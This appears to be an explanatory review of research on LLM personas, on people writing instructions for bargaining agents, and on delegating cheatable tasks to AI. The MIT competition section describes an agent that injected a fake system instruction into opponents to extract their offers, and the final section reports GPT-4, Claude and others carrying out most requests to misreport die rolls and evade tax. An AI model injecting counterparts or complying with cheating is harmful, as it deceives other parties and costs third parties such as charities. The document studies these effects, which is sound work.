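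Neither study used personas, and their tests can't distinguish a model's own beliefs from those of a persona it is playing. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass. Similarly, an actor who plays a convinced partisan well will make statements, estimates and bets that are consistent with one another.

### Motivated reasoning

People engage in motivated reasoning when they reach the conclusion they want instead of the one the evidence supports. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this with a table of results that is easy to misread. Some participants saw it as a trial of a skin cream, others as a study of gun control. This invented table works the same way:

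| | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a gun ban | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| Cities without a ban | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The 210 stands out and makes the ban look effective, but crime fell in a larger share of the cities without one. A reader who likes the idea that the ban works has little reason to calculate the percentages. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) attributes such errors to a norm tied to the reader's social identity, which steers the reasoning towards a sophisticated justification.

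In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) gave eight models this kind of task, using eight personas based on four political and demographic attributes, including party and gender. Political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate the gun-control evidence correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (a rise from 40% to 76% correct, for example, would be a 90% increase). In a second task, the models judged whether news headlines were true. Personas reduced their ability to tell true headlines from false ones by up to 9% compared with no persona. Prompts meant to remove the bias were largely ineffective in both tasks.

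Both figures describe the largest effects, and they use different comparisons, so they don't show that personas distort the reading of tables ten times as much as the reading of headlines. The gun-control task is the better test of bias, because a persona can reasonably change other judgements. Suppose a character is 80% sure that gun bans reduce crime, or odds of 4 to 1, and then sees a study whose result is three times as likely if bans don't work. Bayes' rule divides the odds by three, leaving 4 to 3, or 57%. The character still believes in bans but has treated the study fairly. A motivated reader might treat the same result as only 1.2 times as likely and remain 77% sure. The final opinion alone doesn't show whether a character started with a strong belief or discounted the study, and judgements of headlines have the same problem. The gun-control task avoids it because the task is to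 say what the numbers in a table show, and a starting belief about bans shouldn't affect the answer.

It is less certain that this bias is "human-like". *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models without personas. In one of the original experiments, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position on an energy law. The models' average responses across conditions had no strong positive correlation with people's in any of the four studies. Many models also declined to answer, and only three answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons.

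Pate and colleagues then gave some of the models demographic personas in one experiment, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and still didn't reproduce the human results. They suggest that motivational cues don't affect even models with personas, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one experiment. Their result doesn't contradict that of Dash and colleagues, who changed the persona's identity and not the cues around the evidence. A partisan persona may make a model answer like a partisan without making it respond to social pressure as a partisan would. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that partisan personas made six models more polarised in which persuasive messages they endorsed, though an endorsement is only a stated answer.

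### Reasoning accuracy

Personas can lower accuracy even on questions that have nothing to do with the character's opinions. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave models 19 personas that named a race, gender, religion, disability or political allegiance, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and physics. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. When the researchers asked it directly, the same model answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability.

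Refusals made up 58% of the errors under the disabled persona. In one, the model wrote that a physically disabled person couldn't do legal research. But accuracy also fell on questions that the model answered. On college mathematics questions that it attempted as both an Obama supporter and a Trump supporter, it scored 39% lower as the Trump supporter. Errors like these are harder to notice because the answers contain no stereotype.

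Telling the model to treat the character as equally competent, not to stereotype or not to refuse had little or no effect. Adding relevant expertise to the persona, for example by changing it to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, reduced the gap considerably. The original persona had evidently kept the model from using knowledge it still had.

The prompts probably contributed to these results. One of the three required answers that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which is almost a request to guess how well such a person would do. Nothing about the personas justifies a low guess, so the stereotypes came from the model. The damage affected 80% of the personas in the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 and 42% in GPT-4 Turbo.

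These models are all old, but later ones still show some of this sensitivity. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that irrelevant persona details could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points.

### Expert personas

There is only weak evidence that telling a model "You are an expert in physics" makes its answers more accurate, though many prompt guides recommend opening with such a line. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, a 2023 test of roles on 2,410 questions in 26 subjects, found no improvement, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference.

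*Playing Pretend* (2025), a Wharton School report, tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas matched to the subject generally made no significant difference to accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often lowered accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested factual accuracy by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the four possible answers, so a refusal or a long explanation in character couldn't have affected the score.

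These results differ mainly on whether an expert persona helps a little, hurts a little or does nothing, and the answer seems to depend on the model and the task. A persona adds no facts to a model. An assistant whose post-training already pushes it to answer correctly therefore gains little from being told it is an expert, but a toddler persona can lead it to answer below its ability. Expert personas may still help with tone or format.

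### Depicting a belief or holding it

When a model with a partisan persona gives a wrong answer about the gun-control table, the persona may have changed how the model weighed the evidence, or the model may have understood the table and accurately portrayed a person who would misread it.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell true statements from false ones. They then gave Llama-3.3-70B and a smaller model 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods that people in the figures' time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with falsehoods that those people would have rejected.

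With a persona prompt, Llama identified itself as the character every time. Under all 15 personas, the probe scored errors from the character's period as slightly more true than other falsehoods, but close to them and far from the truths. So the model mostly said what Darwin would say while still representing the period's errors as false.

The model's behaviour when challenged was consistent with the probe's results. The researchers had it assert a claim in character, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After some training on 300 in-character answers, Llama portrayed the character more convincingly than when it was only prompted, but it still defended the period's errors only 14.2% of the time. It defended claims that were true both then and now 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. It often retracted an error while staying in character. Models that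 were only prompted defended the errors even less often, while deeper character training made the model defend them much more often.

This is good evidence for depiction, but it covers settled facts that the model had learned before it was given the persona. The gun-control table is new to the model, which has to work out the answer and may do so in character. Smolin and Wilder measured how much the reasoning affects the answer. They had two models, without personas, write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written. A persona that steers the reasoning could therefore change the conclusion without changing what the model had already learned.

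Probes are also less reliable in long conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed one conversation in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious and another in which it ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the internal measure of factuality had flipped for questions about the topic, so that false answers looked more factual than true ones. The measure stayed roughly the same for questions about basic science. A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect. The model may have changed what it treated as true, or the measure may have stopped tracking truth. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes research suggesting that models have no single internal direction for truth, and that some directions apply only to particular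 subjects.

### Telling the two apart

A follow-up to the gun-control task could separate the two interpretations by asking the model both what the character would conclude and what the table shows. A model that is only depicting a partisan should get both right. If it gives the partisan's answer to both questions, the persona has probably affected how it reads the evidence. A correct answer about the table wouldn't be conclusive, though, because a model can report a fact correctly and still not act on it, as in the colour choices Ren and colleagues studied.

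In another test, researchers could remove the persona after the model has written its reasoning but before it answers. If the model corrects itself, it was probably portraying the persona's mistake. If it doesn't, the reasoning may have misled it, though it might also be staying consistent with its earlier text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show a fresh copy of the model the same reasoning, presented as someone else's work.

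Asking an agent for a probability before and after each piece of evidence would show whether the persona changed its starting belief or the weight it gave the evidence. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for the probability five times in a separate context that mentions no actions or payoffs, then averages the answers. This method would suit persona experiments, but the persona would have to stay in the separate context.

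The prompts meant to remove bias could have failed under either explanation. A model that has misread the table can't fix an error it hasn't detected, while a model playing a partisan may treat "be unbiased" as an instruction to the character, who already feels unbiased.

### When the agent acts on the answer

An agent that works over several steps also decides what evidence to collect and when to stop. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents without personas wrote down their current belief as they worked. In one group of tasks, the untrained agents had collected enough evidence to settle the question by the time they answered in only 11% of episodes. Taking random steps up to the limit would have produced enough evidence every time. A persona that makes an agent confident or impatient could make it stop even earlier, and its beliefs could then be wrong even if it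 weighed every piece of evidence correctly.

An agent can also treat its character's beliefs as assumptions when it makes decisions. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a design for persona agents, stores the character's beliefs as records that the agent consults on later turns and revises after important events. If such an agent records that steel frames never crack, it bases its next decision on that record, whether or not the model would agree out of character.

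If Dana's agent pays $200 for a cracked frame, she loses the same money whether it misjudged the photographs or played a fan who would have, but the remedy differs. If the model is only depicting the fan, it can still produce the right answer, and she could get it by asking the agent to step out of character before it pays. If the persona has distorted the agent's reasoning, she would do better to have a separate agent with no persona inspect the photographs and use the steel-fan agent only to chat with the seller.

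## When people write the instructions for agents that bargain for them

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in the experiments so far and could make them as different as they liked, as Jeon and colleagues did with their competitive and altruistic hagglers. People who instruct their own agents may write prompts that differ much less, or in ways no researcher would think to test. In three studies, people supplied the instructions for the agents that bargained for them. In two of these, what people wrote was clearly related to how well their agents did. In the third, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect, although giving it a stronger model did.

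### One used car and many playbooks

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that haggled over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. If the agents failed to agree, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000. A deal therefore gave them a surplus of $4,000 to divide.

Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for both roles, after seeing examples of good and bad prompts. They could simulate negotiations as many times as they wanted before submitting. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds.

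The participants' bonus depended only on the surplus their agents captured, so they all had the same goal. Normally, one seller's agent might accept less than another's because the seller is in a hurry or wants to be kind. Here, participants had no such reason to write different playbooks, so any differences in the results had to come from how they pursued the goal, or from chance.

Chance is a serious possibility because the same two prompts can produce different prices each time the agents run. Imas and colleagues therefore took as their null hypothesis that the model's randomness explained all the variation. To test it, they crossed the agents, which means pairing each person's agent with the agents of many other people. This invented table shows the seller's gain in four such pairings:

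| | Carl's buying agent | Eva's buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's selling agent | $2,800 | $2,000 |
| Ben's selling agent | $1,900 | $1,100 |

If Ann's agent had met only Carl's and Ben's had met only Eva's, Ann's would have earned $1,700 more than Ben's, and nobody could have told how much of the gap came from the sellers' agents and how much from the buyers'. The full table shows that Ann's agent earns $900 more than Ben's against either buyer, and that Carl's agent concedes $800 more than Eva's to either seller.

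Real results are less tidy. A standard way to describe the gain of seller i against buyer j is

gᵢⱼ = m + sᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where m is the average gain, sᵢ is the effect of the seller's author, bⱼ is the effect of the buyer's author, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, including chance. Chance mostly averages out over many opponents. If it typically moves a single result by $800, it moves an average over 100 opponents by only about $80, so a steady $900 gap between two authors would be easy to see.

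Imas and colleagues found that results varied with who wrote the agent's instructions. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, who designs an agent matters "as much as, and often more than, shared information or code".

### What explains the differences between authors

In slides presenting the study, Imas and colleagues report that participants' personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, while embeddings of their prompts explained 63%. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

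The agents had no information about their principals apart from the prompts, so any effect of a principal's characteristics must have come through the prompts' text. The gap between the two figures means that people with the same measured characteristics wrote playbooks that performed very differently. The 63% needs some caution because an embedding often contains hundreds of numbers, so a statistical model can fit chance patterns in the data unless researchers test it on prompts that weren't used to fit it.

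eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study by a company that sells simulated customers, attributes about 73% of the variation to who wrote the two playbooks. The company benefits if prompts matter a lot, so its figures carry less weight than the researchers' own. The 73% is still compatible with the 63%, because the author effect includes everything about a playbook that helps or hurts against all opponents, and an embedding captures only part of that. The remaining 27% would come from chance and from how particular pairs of playbooks interacted.

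Imas and colleagues also compared these negotiations with bargaining between people, who haggled in pairs over the same car in real time. Outcomes varied at least as much with agents as with people, although one might expect them to become more alike if everyone delegates to the same model. The difference seems small, since eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher with agents, which makes the standard deviation only about 8% higher. The company also says that about 35% of the human deals split the surplus equally, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals. People may settle on an even split because it feels fair or is easy to agree on, whereas an agent with instructions for maximising surplus has less reason to accept one.

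Gender and personality helped predict how well people's agents did, sometimes in the opposite direction from human bargaining. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men as sellers when they bargained in person, but their selling agents did better than men's. One possible reason is that the author of a playbook can decide calmly and in advance how firm to be, instead of having to refuse offers while someone waits for an answer. The study wasn't designed to test this explanation, and a gender gap in one experiment with one car may not appear elsewhere.

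### Machine fluency

Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". It may not match how well a person negotiates or how much they like haggling. They found that it varied substantially between people and that people's characteristics partly predicted it. They see it as a possible new source of inequality, since two people with the same model and the same goal could get quite different amounts of money.

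The experiment measured fluency by results, so the measure may reflect effort as well as skill. Testing was free but took time, and the financial reward for more testing was small. The bonus was the average of a participant's surplus as buyer and as seller, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents captured an extra $500 in each role would earn 50 cents more. Because any two agents had at most $4,000 to share, the average bonus couldn't exceed $2. Some participants who appeared to lack fluency may have decided that more testing wasn't worth the time, and they might have written better playbooks if a real car had been at stake.

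Skill at writing instructions could also be specific to a task. Someone who has bought several used cars knows that a dealer's price is a useful threat, and can put that in a playbook without being good at instructing a model for other tasks. Asking the same people to write instructions for an unrelated job, such as planning a trip, would show whether those who did well the first time do well again.

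### The prompt as an incomplete contract

An employment contract, like Dana's prompt for selling her bicycle, is incomplete because it can't list every decision the employee will face. Employers usually rely on incentives to fill the gaps. A salesperson on commission has a reason to seek a good price even in situations the contract doesn't mention.

Imas and colleagues view a prompt as also being an incomplete contract, but the principal can't make up for its gaps by paying a commission, because the agent doesn't work for pay. When the prompt doesn't cover a situation, the agent's behavior depends on a model whose objective the principal can't see. Suppose a playbook says to open at $21,500 and come down in steps of $250, but not what to do if the buyer repeats the same offer four times. The agent might hold firm, walk away or quickly agree to split the difference, depending on its training.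 Imas and colleagues call the resulting risk "specification hazard". An agent may follow the playbook faithfully and still not do what its author wanted, whereas in the usual principal-agent problem, an employee knows what the employer wants but may not bother to do it.

Testing a prompt should reduce this risk, because the writer can find and close gaps. But Imas and colleagues argue that testing also makes the prompt more personal, because the writer has to decide which simulated outcomes need fixing and when to stop. Someone who thinks $20,000 is the only realistic price will be satisfied when the agent gets it, while someone more ambitious will keep revising. Both want the most money, but their different beliefs about what counts as a good result end up in their playbooks.

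### The negotiation competition at MIT

The Camry study shows that prompts matter but gives little evidence about which features of a prompt help. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied two such features, warmth and dominance, using a much larger set of negotiations. They ran a competition modelled on Robert Axelrod's tournaments from around 1980, in which experts submitted strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents completed 180,098 negotiations.

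Participants practised with the sale of a used lamp, then received feedback from a preliminary round over the price of a table. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three role-plays. One was over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The other two, a rental agreement and a job offer, each had several issues to settle, and both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them. For instance, a tenant who doesn't mind a long lease can offer one in return for lower rent.

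The organisers based the prizes on money, how much value the two sides created together, how the other agent rated the experience, and how quickly the negotiation ended. Two competitors could therefore write different prompts because they cared about different criteria, a possibility the Camry study had tried to rule out.

GPT-4.5 read every prompt and scored it from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic and understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and firm and advocating for one's own needs. One researcher also rated some prompts as a check.

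A prompt can tell an agent to be both empathetic and aggressive. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, whose prompt said "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist" but also told it to use what it learned from listening to extract every bit of value from the deal. The agent did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the effect of each trait with an equation of the form

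outcome = β₀ + β₁ · warmth + β₂ · dominance + error

Here β₁ is the expected change in the outcome when warmth rises by one unit and dominance stays the same, and β₂ is the expected change when dominance rises by one unit and warmth stays the same. The analysis of whether the agents reached a deal used a version of the regression suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

Warm agents reached deals more often than cold ones. Over all negotiations, including those that failed, they also claimed more value in the chair sale, earned more points in the contract negotiations and left a better impression. In contract negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. They could still average more overall because they closed more deals. For example, if a hypothetical warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations at an average of 45 points and a cold one closes 70% at 55 points,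 the warm agent averages 40.5 points and the cold one 38.5, counting failures as zero.

Dominant agents claimed more value in the chair sale, whether or not the researchers counted failed negotiations, and earned more points in the contract deals they completed. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominance secures better terms but makes an impasse more likely. The evidence about impasses is less direct. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations ended without a deal more often. But negotiations that are going badly also tend to take longer, so the length may be more a result of the impasse than a cause.

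Comparing only completed deals may also exaggerate how much warmth reduces an agent's gains within a deal. A warm agent may close deals with stubborn opponents who would have walked away from a cold one. Those deals are probably worth less, and they would lower the warm agent's average even if it got the same terms as the cold agent from everyone else.

Some of the most successful prompts gave their agents specific procedures. The overall winner, NegoMate, told its agent that before making an offer, it should work out its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away. Another agent, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. The trick made it one of the best agents at claiming value, but the agent ranked near the bottom for the impression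 it left. Its author had explicitly asked for the deception, rather than setting a vague goal that invited cheating.

Competitors also chose their own prompts, so the study can't establish that warmth caused the better results. Someone who thinks to ask for empathy may also write clearer instructions or know more about negotiation. Changing only the sentences about warmth in a fixed set of prompts would help isolate its effect. Warmth may also matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves, as Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

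### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, the prices they had in mind, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. The researchers turned each person's answers into a system prompt. The agents then traded in a Slack channel without consulting anyone, each with a $100 budget. In the run that the employees later honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

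The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The people, goods and instructions stayed the same across all four runs, but the model behind a participant's agent sometimes changed.

On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike went for $38 when a Haiku agent sold it and for $65 when an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer. The participants hardly noticed these differences. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals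 by Haiku agents 4.06.

The researchers had Claude read the interviews and label whether each participant had asked for aggressive bargaining. One participant had told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After the researchers adjusted for asking price, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to make a sale.

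The agents could follow instructions about style. When a participant called Rowan asked for the manner of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", his agent kept it up throughout and even pretended to wipe away tears while haggling. The prompt changed how the agent talked, but there is no evidence that it changed the prices.

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than the instructions in this experiment. It acknowledges that this result is somewhat in tension with the Camry study.

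### How strong the null result is

Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average than other buyers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.778). These numbers imply a standard error of about $2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more. An aggressive instruction could therefore have saved buyers as much as the stronger model did, and this experiment could easily have missed it.

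The results for whether an item sold are similar. An aggressive seller's item was 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, and an Opus seller's item was 6.6 points more likely than a Haiku seller's. Neither difference was statistically significant. On this measure, Anthropic's data provide little evidence that the model mattered more than the instruction.

The experiment was also better suited to detecting effects of the model than of the instructions. Haiku was assigned at random, and the researchers could compare the same item under both models. But participants chose their own instructions, which stayed the same in all four runs, so measuring the effect of aggressive instructions meant comparing different people selling different things. This makes the estimate less precise and easier to distort.

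Correcting for asking prices is also a problem, because the asking price was part of what the participant told the agent. If Dana tells her agent to ask $200 for her bicycle instead of $170, that is an instruction, and probably a more useful one than "be aggressive". People who want to bargain hard may do so mainly by naming a high price, in which case the correction removes much of the effect the researchers were looking for.

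The corrected result was based on the share of the gap between a seller's minimum and asking prices that the agent captured. Suppose a relaxed seller sets a minimum of $30, asks $50 and sells at $40. A tougher seller of the same item sets a minimum of $40, asks $60 and sells at $50. Both agents have captured half the gap, so the measure shows no difference, although the second seller's instructions brought in $10 more.

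It would also be wrong to credit the whole $6 to the instructions. The $26 difference in asking prices is larger than the average sale price in the market, so aggressive sellers may have owned more expensive things. The data can't show whether they asked more for similar items or had more valuable items to sell. The corrected figure does suggest that an aggressive tone adds little once the agent has its numbers, but it doesn't show that how people instruct their agents is unimportant.

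### Why the studies disagree

The clearest difference is in what the principals wrote. A playbook for the Camry could cover the opening offer, the size of each concession and when to walk away, and its author could test it repeatedly. In Project Deal, a participant answered a few questions, and the researchers turned the answers into a prompt. Claude asked follow-up questions, so a participant who would have written a vague prompt still got a usable one. This may have removed many of the differences in machine fluency that Imas and colleagues found. Short instructions also leave more decisions to the model, which would explain why the model mattered so much in Project Deal.

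The goals and the stakes differed too. In the Camry study, everyone wanted the most surplus, and $4,000 was at stake in one negotiation between two agents. In Project Deal, the median price was $12. A seller who wanted to be nice to colleagues may have been content to get $2 less, so a low price wasn't always a failure. Other buyers and sellers also limited what any agent could gain by haggling. A buyer who found a seller too stubborn could look for something else. Several interested buyers could push up a price without clever bargaining by the seller, as happened when an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and sold it for $65.

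The studies also measured the effect of instructions differently. Imas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in outcomes the whole text could explain, while Anthropic tested whether one feature of the text changed the average outcome. These methods can give different results on the same data. Suppose half of the aggressive prompts raise the seller's price by $3 because they tell the agent to justify its demands, and the other half lower it by $3 because they make the agent insult its buyers. Aggressive prompts would then have no average effect, but the text would still explain a good deal of the variation.

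In the MIT competition, dominance seemed to bring better terms but make some deals less likely. A yes-or-no label for aggression can't distinguish a firm prompt from a ruthless one. MIT Sloan describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose prompt said that only winning mattered. Opponents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 also aimed to get as much as it could, but the label might well have missed it. The competition also had far more data than Project Deal, which had 782 transactions across all four runs, so it could detect much smaller effects.

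The two studies' results differ on models as well as prompts. According to the slides by Imas and colleagues, better models made "not much of a difference" in the Camry negotiations. That would be expected if they gave both sides the better model, since a stronger seller facing a stronger buyer needn't get a higher price. Project Deal's clearest effects appeared where one side had the weaker model. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both used Opus. Those averages cover different items, which may explain part of the gap.

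The difference in measurement is the easiest of these explanations to defend, because it needs no assumptions about how the agents behave. A label for tone leaves out most of what a playbook contains. But this can't explain everything, because if the instructions in Project Deal had been as varied and detailed as the Camry playbooks, at least some of their effect should have shown up in the prices. Nobody has yet analysed the full text of the Project Deal prompts the way Imas and colleagues did.

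### Experiments that could settle it

As an easy first step, each team could run the other's analysis. Imas and colleagues could label their playbooks as aggressive or not and see how much of the surplus the label predicts. If it predicts almost nothing while the embeddings predict 63%, the two studies may not conflict. Anthropic could test whether the full text of its prompts predicts prices, though the result would be harder to interpret because people's belongings differ.

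A new experiment would have to separate the effects of tone, asking price, author and model, which existing studies partly mix together. Every participant could sell the same items and give instructions in two forms, a short interview and a full playbook. The researchers would randomly add either an aggressive or a friendly sentence, randomly set the asking and minimum prices, and independently assign a strong or a weak model to each side. Each selling agent would meet every buying agent several times to separate the author's effect from luck. Participants would earn money only from the surplus, as in the Camry study.

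In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose a method that could be used to test the effect of tone. They would give agents set levels of warmth and dominance, such as 50 out of 100 for each, and pair every combination with every other. This would show whether warmth itself helps, and whether dominance works only against opponents who give in. They warn that raising a trait from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the effect may vary between models.

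The stakes and the number of competitors also need to vary. Half of the negotiations could involve a single expensive item and two agents with nobody else to deal with, and the other half many cheap items and many competing agents. If the length of the instructions explains the disagreement, outcomes should vary a lot between authors with playbooks and only a little with interviews, even for the same item. If the market explains it, outcomes should vary little between authors in the crowded market, even with playbooks. If the random asking prices move the final prices but the aggressive sentence doesn't, Anthropic's participants influenced their agents mainly through the numbers they gave.

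All three studies had agents bargain alone from start to finish. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which compares AI advisers, coaches and delegates, criticises earlier work on customised negotiators for leaving out practical design choices. One such choice is whether the agent must ask before it accepts an offer. A principal who can reject a bad deal doesn't need to foresee it in the prompt, so poorly written instructions might do less harm. Letting half of the participants in the experiment above approve deals would show how much of the gap between good and bad authors remains.

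## When people delegate a task they could cheat on

The principals in the bargaining studies mostly wanted more money, which their agents could get honestly by bargaining well. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used tasks in which an agent could earn more for its principal only by lying, so anyone who asked for more money was asking for a lie, even if the instruction didn't mention one.

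### The die-roll task

Researchers have used the die-roll task in hundreds of studies of honesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports a number from 1 to 6, and earns that many cents. Köbis and colleagues showed everyone the same ten rolls. Participants earned 35 cents if they reported every roll honestly and 60 cents if they reported ten sixes.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple computer program report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways. Some gave it explicit rules for which number to report for each face of the die. Some trained it on example data, using one of three sets of earlier reports, which were accurate, sometimes too high, or all sixes. Some gave it a high-level goal by setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

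In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to these four conditions. In the second, with 801 people, delegation was optional, and about half of those offered the choice delegated. The table shows the percentages of people who were honest and who cheated as much as possible, excluding those who declined to delegate.

| Who reported, and how | Honest, first experiment | Honest, second experiment | Fully dishonest, first | Fully dishonest, second |
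|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 95 | 95 | 5 or less | 5 or less |
| Program, explicit rules | 75 | 77 | 14 | 12 |
| Program, example data | 51 | 47 | 40 | 39 |
| Program, high-level goal | 12 | 16 | 29 | 43 |

Nobody in the first experiment chose whether to delegate, so its results can't be due to dishonest people seeking out the machine.

### Why a vague goal might make cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's desire not to seem dishonest to themselves or others, which leads them to give up some of the gains from cheating. Someone writing rules has to state the lie, for example "if the die shows 1, report 6". Someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" gets the same lie without stating it, because the program works out the false reports. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan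 compares setting the dial to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way, instead of telling them exactly how to lie on the form.

Follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann, which Nils Köbis describes in the same interview, supports this account. People misused a setting less when it was labeled "maximize cheating" than when it was labeled "maximize profit". Explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse, though it should have if people had cheated because they didn't understand what the machine would do.

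This account doesn't explain every result in the table. Explicit rules leave no room for vagueness, yet honesty still fell from 95% to about 75% when people wrote them, which the researchers had not expected. Delegating seems to weaken honesty by itself, even when the principal has to spell out the lie.

The 12% to 16% counted as honest includes only participants who set the dial to the "maximize accuracy" end, so those who left it in the middle counted as partly dishonest. Setting the dial at random would have produced a similar share, one in seven or about 14%. But 29% to 43% chose the opposite end, two to three times the share expected by chance, so participants clearly leaned towards profit. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

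### Instructions in free text

Those two experiments used no language model. In a third, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, one for a chatbot and one for a human agent, and also reported rolls themselves. They then said what they had wanted each agent to report. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions were meant to produce some cheating. That is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial, even though people writing freely could be as vague as "maximize profit".

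The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the person. In a later experiment on taxes they found a small difference. Principals wanted chatbots to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents 85.0%. So the very high rates of cheating appeared with one kind of interface, and people who write prompts may behave differently. The comparison between chatbots and human agents is imperfect because participants first watched videos of agents following honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions, and each person wrote for both kinds of agent, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

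Independent raters judged that about 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, a larger share than the people who wrote them admitted to. Either some writers understated what they had wanted, or the raters saw hints that weren't there.

### What human agents and models did

The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. The human agents could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the principal wanted. When the principal wanted full cheating, human agents fully complied 42% of the time and reported honestly 50%. GPT-4 fully complied 93% of the time. The gap remained when the agents received instructions written for the other kind of agent, so it didn't come from people phrasing their requests differently for machines.

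Three other models behaved much like GPT-4. In a further test using only the instructions written for chatbots, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of the fully dishonest requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

In the tax experiment, cheating meant less money for a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $1 would keep 65 cents by declaring all of it, or the full dollar by declaring nothing. When principals wanted to declare nothing, human agents fully complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61% of the time. Compliance by the four models ranged from 58% to 75%, lower than in the dice experiment. Köbis and colleagues suggest that tax evasion may trigger well-known ethical norms that a die roll doesn't.

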